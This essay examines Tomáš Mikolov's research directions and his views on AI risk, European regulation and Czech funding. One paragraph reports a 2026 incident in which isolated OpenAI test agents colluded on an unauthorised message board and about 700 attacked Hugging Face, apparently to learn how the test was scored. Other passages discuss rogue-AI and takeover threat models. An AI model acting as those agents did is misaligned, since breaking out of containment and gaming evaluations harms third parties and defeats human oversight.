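Companies have since built capable systems in the opposite order, first training a language model on an enormous amount of text and only then giving it tasks with rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. This raised the share of problems the model solved on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The *Roadmap* was therefore right about the value of automatic tasks and rewards, and about language as the channel for teaching. But the model DeepSeek started from had already been trained on 14.8 trillion word pieces. Training on text first, an approach Mikolov had doubted in 2012, supplied the basic skills that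 the teacher in the *Roadmap* was meant to build up one at a time.

### Networks that remember more

A learner of this kind also has to store what it has been taught, and ordinary recurrent networks forget quickly. In *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), Mikolov and four colleagues at Facebook added a second, slower state:

$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,B\,x_t + \alpha\,s_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current word, $B$ is a matrix of weights, and $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.95. Each step keeps 95% of the old state, so a word's contribution falls to half after about 14 steps and to 8% after 50. The state is a fading average of recent words, which is enough to keep track of the topic but not of who did what to whom. The network has a simpler design than an LSTM and did about as well on the Penn Treebank.

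The next step was a memory that could support an algorithm. Joulin and Mikolov described it in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015). A stack is a pile from which one can take only the top item. At each step their network can push a new item on or pop the top one off. A hard choice between the two would have no gradient, so the network does a bit of both:

$$s_t[0] = a_{\text{push}}\,\sigma(D\,h_t) + a_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[1]$$

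Here $s_t[0]$ is the top of the stack, $s_{t-1}[1]$ is the item that lay just below the top, $h_t$ is the network's ordinary state, and $D$ is a matrix of weights. The two amounts $a$ add up to 1, and when one of them is close to 1, this behaves like a real stack.

Joulin and Mikolov's simplest test used strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Nobody can predict where the first b will come, but the number of a's determines everything after it. A network with a stack can push once for every a and pop once for every b, and when the stack is empty the string must be over. They trained on strings with fewer than 20 of each letter and tested on up to 60. The stack network got the long strings right, which it could not have done by memorising, while an ordinary recurrent network failed beyond the lengths it had seen. LSTMs also managed the simplest patterns,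 but not all the harder ones. The stack network also learned to add binary numbers.

These are tiny problems, and the stack did not become a standard part of language models. Transformers get much of the same benefit more crudely, by keeping the whole text available. A model that writes out its working before it answers can also use that text as a scratchpad.

### Systems that grow more complex

Mikolov had hoped that recurrent networks would be a shortcut to complex systems, with emergence happening inside their memory. He told TU Delft that the memory of typical networks was too limited for this, and he turned to complex systems themselves.

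The Game of Life, his usual example, runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. None of these rules moves a cell, but one arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along the diagonal. Mikolov sees natural intelligence as a product of evolution, in the broad sense of simple rules producing complexity when they run for long enough. He wants AI that can also grow more complex by itself, which he thinks could make machine learning "truly creative".

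Mikolov doesn't think evolutionary algorithms will lead to general AI. These algorithms make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best on a fitness function, a fixed measure of success. He sees this as ordinary optimisation with random directions instead of computed gradients, and thinks it soon stagnates. The Game of Life, by contrast, produces new patterns without any randomness.

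An older experiment supports half of this. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where some dead ends lay close to the exit. When they rewarded the robot for getting near the exit, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they rewarded it for ending up anywhere new, 39 of 40 did. Both versions used the same kind of random changes, so the fixed goal, not the randomness, caused the stagnation. Evolutionary algorithms can therefore avoid this stagnation if their designers choose a different reward.

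Searching for systems that keep producing new structure requires a way to recognise them. If each cell in a grid has two possible states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, there are $2^{512}$ possible rules, too many to inspect by eye. Hugo Cisneros, Josef Sivic and Mikolov proposed several automatic measures in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019). The simplest is the size of the grid after compression with an ordinary file-compression program. A blank grid shrinks to almost nothing, random noise hardly shrinks, and structured patterns fall in between. But a repeating pattern that never changes also falls in between, so the size of one compressed grid cannot be used to tell whether a system keeps producing new structure.

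They therefore also trained a small neural network to predict a cell from the cells around it at one moment, and tested it on the same system at another. If the network is wrong about 2% of the cells both times (the numbers are invented), the later grid contains nothing that the network hadn't already learned. With pure noise, it might be wrong about 50% both times, which also shows no change. If its errors rise from 2% to 8%, the system has produced new patterns. Using such measures, the team automatically found rules with moving structures like those in the Game of Life, and some of the patterns resembled simple forms of artificial life.

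They found a way to detect interesting patterns, which is very far from intelligence. New patterns need not be useful, and none of these systems learned to do a task. From a random start on a finite grid, the Game of Life usually stagnates too, settling into still blocks and small repeating shapes. Cisneros and his co-authors claimed only that open-ended evolution might be a prerequisite for general AI, and Mikolov himself says that researchers don't understand this direction well.

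### Ideas and computing power

Mikolov argues for spending time on unfashionable ideas because he believes ideas drove the rise of deep learning and computing power was secondary. This is a claim about the past, which he illustrates with the example of running the RNNLM on 1990s hardware. He grants that more powerful computers were crucial for adoption by industry.

Later research is mixed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This was rapid progress, but they found that growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the algorithmic gain came from changes such as replacing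 LSTMs with Transformers. These changes help far more in large models than in small ones, so someone with a 1990s computer would have missed most of the benefit.

A comparison of two large models gives more support to Mikolov's view that better methods are valuable. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each word piece, and training takes about six operations per weight used. Training on 14.8 trillion word pieces therefore took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ that Meta reported for its model. That is still nearly 70 million times what a processor doing ten billion operations a second could do in eight weeks, the time a large RNNLM took to train. DeepSeek made its savings by improving a Transformer,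 so the comparison doesn't support the suspicion that the methods everyone is building on are wrong.

### BottleCap AI

Mikolov's company, BottleCap AI, is also trying to improve language models. In May 2025, a month after it started, it set a goal of making the most prominent models 100 times more efficient and said it already had an algorithm that cut training costs by up to 50%. It did not say how large the models were or what it had compared them with, so outsiders can't judge the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it amounts to at most one doubling of efficiency, and a hundredfold gain would take between six and seven doublings.

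Anyone can download and check the company's ThinkingCap models. They save computing power when a model is used rather than when it is trained. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users pay for every token, or word piece. BottleCap AI made *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B* by further training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to shorten this reasoning. Across 12 benchmarks unlike its training data, reasoning was 45.8% shorter on average, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.7%. On seven benchmarks similar to the training data, reasoning was 57.7% shorter and accuracy rose by one point.

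| Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ThinkingCap | Reasoning tokens, original | Reasoning tokens, ThinkingCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 85.5% | 83.8% | 10,777 | 3,351 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (contest mathematics) | 88.0% | 84.7% | 39,277 | 27,388 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.7% | 84.3% | 15,744 | 10,158 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, similar to training data) | 93.3% | 96.5% | 3,175 | 648 |

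Of the four benchmarks in the table, contest mathematics needs the longest reasoning and shows the smallest reduction in tokens. BottleCap AI reports a 38% reduction for these problems, but this figure averages the percentage saved on each question, so a short question counts as much as a long one. The total number of tokens fell by only 30%. The drop in accuracy on these problems is within the margin of error. Some of the improvement in programming may come from answers that the original model never finished. Across the 12 benchmarks, the share of responses that ran out of space while still reasoning fell from 2.9% to 0.4%.

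The later free models cut reasoning by less. The second cut it by 37% on average, Sedlák reported in *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model*. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron cut it by just under 23%, according to Sedlák's *Češi vylepšili umělou inteligenci od Nvidie*. Versions of Google's Gemma 4 and another Alibaba model reached about 39%, and the company sells "Pro" editions of both that reach 60% or slightly more, Sedlák wrote in *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*.

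These savings are useful and fit Mikolov's belief that better methods can replace some computing power. They also come from the kind of gradual improvement to other people's models that he complained about in 2018 and 2023. BottleCap AI says it also designs new architectures, and it runs a news app on its own model, CAP1. None of its published results involves complex systems.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

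In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of building on his work without credit, as Český rozhlas reported in *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen his work.

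The proof is the strongest evidence yet against the suspicion that the field chose the wrong approach. Mikolov had hoped that systems growing in complexity would make machines creative. Agents built on language models, without open-ended evolution, have now proved something that generations of mathematicians could not. The proof took 10,000 agents, so it is also hard to call computing power secondary, at least for problems of this size. If Buckmaster is right that a human idea contributed to the proof, the result would support Mikolov's emphasis on ideas but be a less impressive example of machine creativity.

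Proofs are also unusually convenient for training AI, because a program can check every step and reward success. General AI would have to handle many tasks that have no such checker, so Mikolov could still be right that language models lack something. He could even cite them as support for his view. Training one repeats a simple rule, predict the next word and adjust the weights, trillions of times and produces abilities that nobody programmed, which is close to his description of a complex system. But if language models count as complex systems, his argument is no longer a reason to look for another route to general AI.

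## AI risk, regulation and Europe's position

From 2016 to 2024, Mikolov repeatedly told interviewers and audiences that people exaggerate the danger of AI destroying humanity, though his reasons changed over that time.

In a February 2016 interview, Sputnik's *Deus Ex Machina*, Mikolov dismissed the idea that a "super-clever AI having God-like powers" would suddenly turn the world into paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a harmless goal without limit. He said that flying to space had not meant flying to the stars two years later. He expected weaker machines to come before stronger ones, over perhaps tens of years, but acknowledged that nobody knows how far human intelligence is from the best possible. He thought AI assistants might one day threaten privacy, but he wasn't worried about "the next quite a few years". ChatGPT appeared less than seven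 years later, and Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about a month in 2023.

He went further in August 2018 at a Prague conference on human-level AI, where, according to Brown in *Not Creating A.I. May Be a Bigger Threat to Humanity*, he asked, "What if actually not achieving A.I. is the biggest existential threat for humans?" He attributed fear of AI to science fiction, but agreed with Elon Musk that a symbiosis of people and machines could stop computers from taking over. Later that year, according to Tyl's summary, he told DVTV that stronger technology brings more risk but that AI will be safer than weapons. Being safer than weapons is a low standard, and armies also put AI into weapons.

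In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, Mikolov warned against "wide-eyed assumptions about AI being close to some Terminators". He told The Recursive's *CEE Journey to AI Excellence* that the debate at the time was "overblown" and that people should discuss the ethics of AI as they discuss the ethics of the internet, social networks or smartphones. The journalist Čestmír Strakatý summed up a podcast with him in January 2024 as "AI is not a threat", according to CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý*. This is the host's wording and may be blunter than Mikolov's own.

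That autumn he talked on stage with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. According to Krutský (2024), in *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*, both men criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize, for his warnings about AI. They also wondered whether AI differs in kind from earlier technology. Mikolov's conclusion was thus the same in 2024 as in 2016. But these remarks all predate the events of 2026, so they can't show what he thinks of them.

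### Gradual progress

His argument from 2016 can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will become smarter in small steps over decades, so weaker machines will come before stronger ones.
2. People will notice dangerous behaviour in the weaker machines and correct it before they build the stronger ones.
3. So a small mistake will not suddenly leave people facing a machine far smarter than they are.

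Mikolov stated only the first premise. The second is implied, and without it the argument is not very reassuring, because slow progress helps only if people use the time.

The first premise is also hard to reconcile with the breakthrough he was waiting for in 2018. If one new idea could advance general AI as much as his recurrent network advanced language models, the step might not be small. He could reply that even a breakthrough takes years to develop, as his did.

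Language models have improved in steps, so the first premise has held up fairly well. The second is more doubtful. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company needs six months to test a model and fix what it finds, while the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months. After six months, the newest models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the tested model can. If the doubling time falls to four months, they can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. Progress is smooth in both cases, but the testers fall much further behind when the doubling time is shorter.

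This is roughly the change that METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate doesn't cover less clearly specified work, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But if AI speeds up AI research, each small step can bring the next one sooner. Wiblin writes that the leading companies want AI to design its own successors as soon as possible.

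In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Respekt's *Kdo přežije ve věku AI* (2026) linked the incident to the growing wish to slow AI down.

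Mikolov could fairly cite the break-in as evidence for his view. The agents had no godlike powers, the damage was limited, and people found out while there was still time to react. Gradual progress should provide this sort of early warning. However, the developers had wrongly believed that the agents were isolated. The incident is much better evidence that people can discover such behaviour after the fact than that they will prevent it next time, with more capable agents.

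Mikolov's argument rules out only sudden disasters, so it doesn't address dangers that develop gradually. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and his co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human labour, they argued, this incentive weakens, and people could gradually lose control of their future without any machine rebelling. Michal Pěchouček, the rector of Mikolov's university, holds a milder version of this view. The Czech Technical University (2026) reports that he doesn't fear a science-fiction takeover but sees the biggest danger in people gradually losing the ability to make decisions.

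### The danger of not building AI

The argument from the 2018 talk is different:

1. Technology is becoming more complex, and people are bad at predicting what their decisions will do in 20 or 30 years.
2. A bad decision, for example about new artificial substances that escape into the environment, could be catastrophic.
3. AI could make people much smarter and help them avoid such decisions.
4. So failing to build AI may be a greater existential threat than building it.

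The first three premises are plausible, but they show only that AI would have a large benefit. To reach the conclusion, Mikolov would have to compare that benefit with the risk from AI itself. AI can also add to the dangers he has in mind. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery program proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours after they reversed its scoring to favour toxicity.

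Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't settle how fast or how carefully to build AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about 10% from AI and roughly 9% from all other causes together. The other causes therefore average a bit less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If AI would remove those risks completely once built, delaying it by a year would add only that much risk. Lowering the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9% during that year would be enough to outweigh it. Ord's figures are guesses, and the calculation leaves out everyone whom earlier AI might have cured of a disease. But the figures would have to be very different to show that, because we need AI, we need it quickly.

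It is harder to say whether a delay would make AI safer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly, because people might become unable to understand and control them. The Czech journalist Petr Koubský told Český rozhlas Plus' *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026) that the risks were clear, but he thought plans for a stock-market listing had motivated the warning. He also doubted that the companies in America could agree among themselves, let alone with China. If he is right, a careful developer that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one.

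### Yoshua Bengio's opposing view

Yoshua Bengio, who worked with Mikolov on exploding gradients and asked him for the first word2vec paper, has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Pehe (2026) recalls in *Neregulovaný vývoj umělé inteligence je hrozba pro lidstvo. Politici přešlapují* that in 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4. That year he also shortened his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.

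In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it has other advantages, such as sharing what it learns with its copies very quickly. If someone gave such a system its own goals and the freedom to pursue them, it could become catastrophically dangerous unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The argument doesn't require AI to advance suddenly, so Mikolov's point about gradual progress doesn't affect most of it.

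Bengio still wants to build powerful AI, but without goals. He and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Such a system could also guard an ordinary AI agent by blocking any planned action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. Critics doubt that the design would be that solid in practice, and frontier models are advancing so fast that it may come too late to matter, according to Wiblin. Bengio said in Novinky.cz's *Jako za covidu. Vlády musí začít jednat, aby ochránily veřejnost před AI* that he expects governments will have to act quickly in the meantime to protect people, as they did during the Covid pandemic.

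Neither man speaks for the whole field. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, science fiction is a poor explanation for Bengio's concern, because so many experts share it.

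Mikolov and Bengio agree that general AI is possible, and both have tried to bring it closer. They disagree about whether people can correct mistakes with AI as they go, as they have with most other technology. The evidence from 2026 favours Bengio, who doubts they can, because the models are improving faster and their developers have already failed to contain some of them.

### American and Chinese dominance

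In 2023, Mikolov ranked an economic threat first. He feared that American and Chinese companies would dominate the industry, "and then all talks about ethics will be futile". He argued that Europe must first have an AI sector of its own.

He was right about the imbalance. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Even BottleCap AI's free models are improved versions of American and Chinese ones.

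"Futile" is too strong, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its systems in Europe, wherever it is based. American companies changed their products to comply with Europe's earlier law on personal data. But a foreign company can also keep its products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU a new model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable rules. Such a refusal would matter less if there were a European alternative.

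The danger of dominance and the one that worries Bengio can both be real, and Bengio himself has warned that AI could concentrate power in very few hands. But if Europe tries to reduce the first danger by hurrying to catch up, it can worsen the second by adding another competitor to the race.

### European rules and start-up hype

Mikolov told The Recursive that "non-experts" had clearly prepared some of the EU plans he had seen without consulting the AI community, though he admitted he didn't follow the subject closely. When he repeated the criticism in another interview, alphai.cz (2024) replied that many critics of the AI Act had probably not read its key passages.

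The charge is wrong as a description of the whole Act. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society in 2018 and drew on their work when it proposed the law in 2021. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so it should have little effect on Mikolov's work at the university.

His complaint that the rules could hurt European industry has better support. Spence reports in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, thinks it goes further than necessary in places. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, objected in e15's *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* that the Act took effect too early and that the EU was amending it before it had properly applied. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for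 high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In its leaflet *AI Act v ČR*, the Czech telecommunications regulator (ČTÚ) promises a minimal national law with no extra bureaucracy. That is close to what Mikolov asked for in 2023, when he said that regulations "should protect us, not hurt us".

In *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* (2026), Věra Jourová, a former vice-president of the European Commission, rejects the idea that only Europeans are cautious about AI. She has a point, since China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and California passed a law on the most advanced models in 2025.

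Mikolov has also criticised how some start-ups talk about AI. CIIRC CTU's *Some startups talk about AI just to be cool, says Tomáš Mikolov* takes its title from a remark he made on a podcast in August 2020. A year earlier, the investment firm MMC Ventures had examined 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and, for about 40% of them, found no evidence that AI was important to the product. In many cases other people had applied the label, so not all of these companies were boasting. But they had little reason to object, because start-ups with the label attracted 15% to 50% more money per funding round.

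### Runners against cyclists

The imbalance between companies and countries also exists between companies and universities. Mikolov compares a student competing with a technology giant to an Olympic runner racing cyclists, who win however good the runner is. The student may have the better idea, but reviewers reject the paper because a model backed by far more computing power scores higher. The Stanford researchers found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

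He told TU Delft that Matt Mahoney, the programmer who influenced him most, had already considered limits on computing when he proposed his text-compression challenge. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, so such a contest tests language models. The Hutter Prize, which grew out of the same work, still limits entrants to a single processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours to compress a billion characters of Wikipedia.

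Newer contests suggest that the proposal can work. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan invited people to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Jordan's work on such speed contests also led to Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion weights.

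The organisers of AlgoPerf, a 2024 contest between training methods, tried to address the advantage that Mikolov expected rich laboratories to keep. They limited how many settings a team could try on each task and added a second track that allowed no manual tuning. Teams led by researchers at Meta won both tracks. Such limits can remove the advantage of greater computing power, but large companies can still hire the best researchers. Small contests would also miss ideas whose benefits appear only in large models, as the Transformer's largely did.

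Outside research, the gap is still growing. According to Novinky.cz's *Závod o nejvýkonnější AI přeje gigantům. Šanci dává menším firmám i čeština*, the most powerful models will keep getting more expensive, which favours the largest companies, but smaller firms can succeed with cheaper models for particular tasks or local languages.

### Czech funding and a national institute

Mikolov returned to the Czech Republic in 2020, planning to set up a research group for fundamental problems and a local AI company. In 2023 he said that he had found good people for both but that public funding of AI research was "almost non-existent". He warned that the country would lose much of its talent. He considered its universities good but too rigid. Some of his students had heard only one basic lecture on language processing in five years, and he wanted a fast programme devoted only to AI. In November 2024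 he complained about funding again in his acceptance speech for a lifetime achievement award, according to ELLIS's *Tomáš Mikolov Receives AI Awards 2024 for Lifetime Contribution to AI*.

Mikolov said that the Czech Republic lagged behind even Poland and Bulgaria in real investment in AI. Unlike the Czech Republic, Bulgaria had opened an AI institute, INSAIT in Sofia, in 2022 and promised it about $100 million over ten years. But the Czech Republic spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development as a whole. According to Eurostat, it spent about 1.8% in 2023, compared with 1.6% in Poland, 0.8% in Bulgaria and an EU average of 2.2%.

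According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe would build seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, for about €30 billion. Private investors put more than three times as much into American AI in 2024 alone. Spending on computing centres also doesn't fund the small groups with unusual ideas that Mikolov wants to support.

His model for a Czech institute was IDEAS NCBR in Warsaw, which the Polish state had founded in 2021. He hoped a Czech version would combine basic research with teaching, support for start-ups and the transfer of results to industry. In October 2024 the supervisory board of IDEAS NCBR replaced its founding head, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, and many researchers protested. The government then set up a separate IDEAS Research Institute, with Sankowski in charge. A Czech institute would need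 better protection from disputes over who runs it.

By the summer of 2026 the Czech Republic had a government commissioner for AI and an AI factory in Ostrava, which *prg.ai newsletter #61* covers. In EU terms, an AI factory is a supercomputer with support for the companies and researchers who use it. In April 2026 six universities and dozens of companies launched a National Artificial Intelligence Center. According to the Czech Technical University, the center is mainly meant to let Czech businesses benefit from universities' existing expertise. The center meets Mikolov's demand for closer links with industry, but it is not the institute for fundamental research and fast teaching that he asked for.
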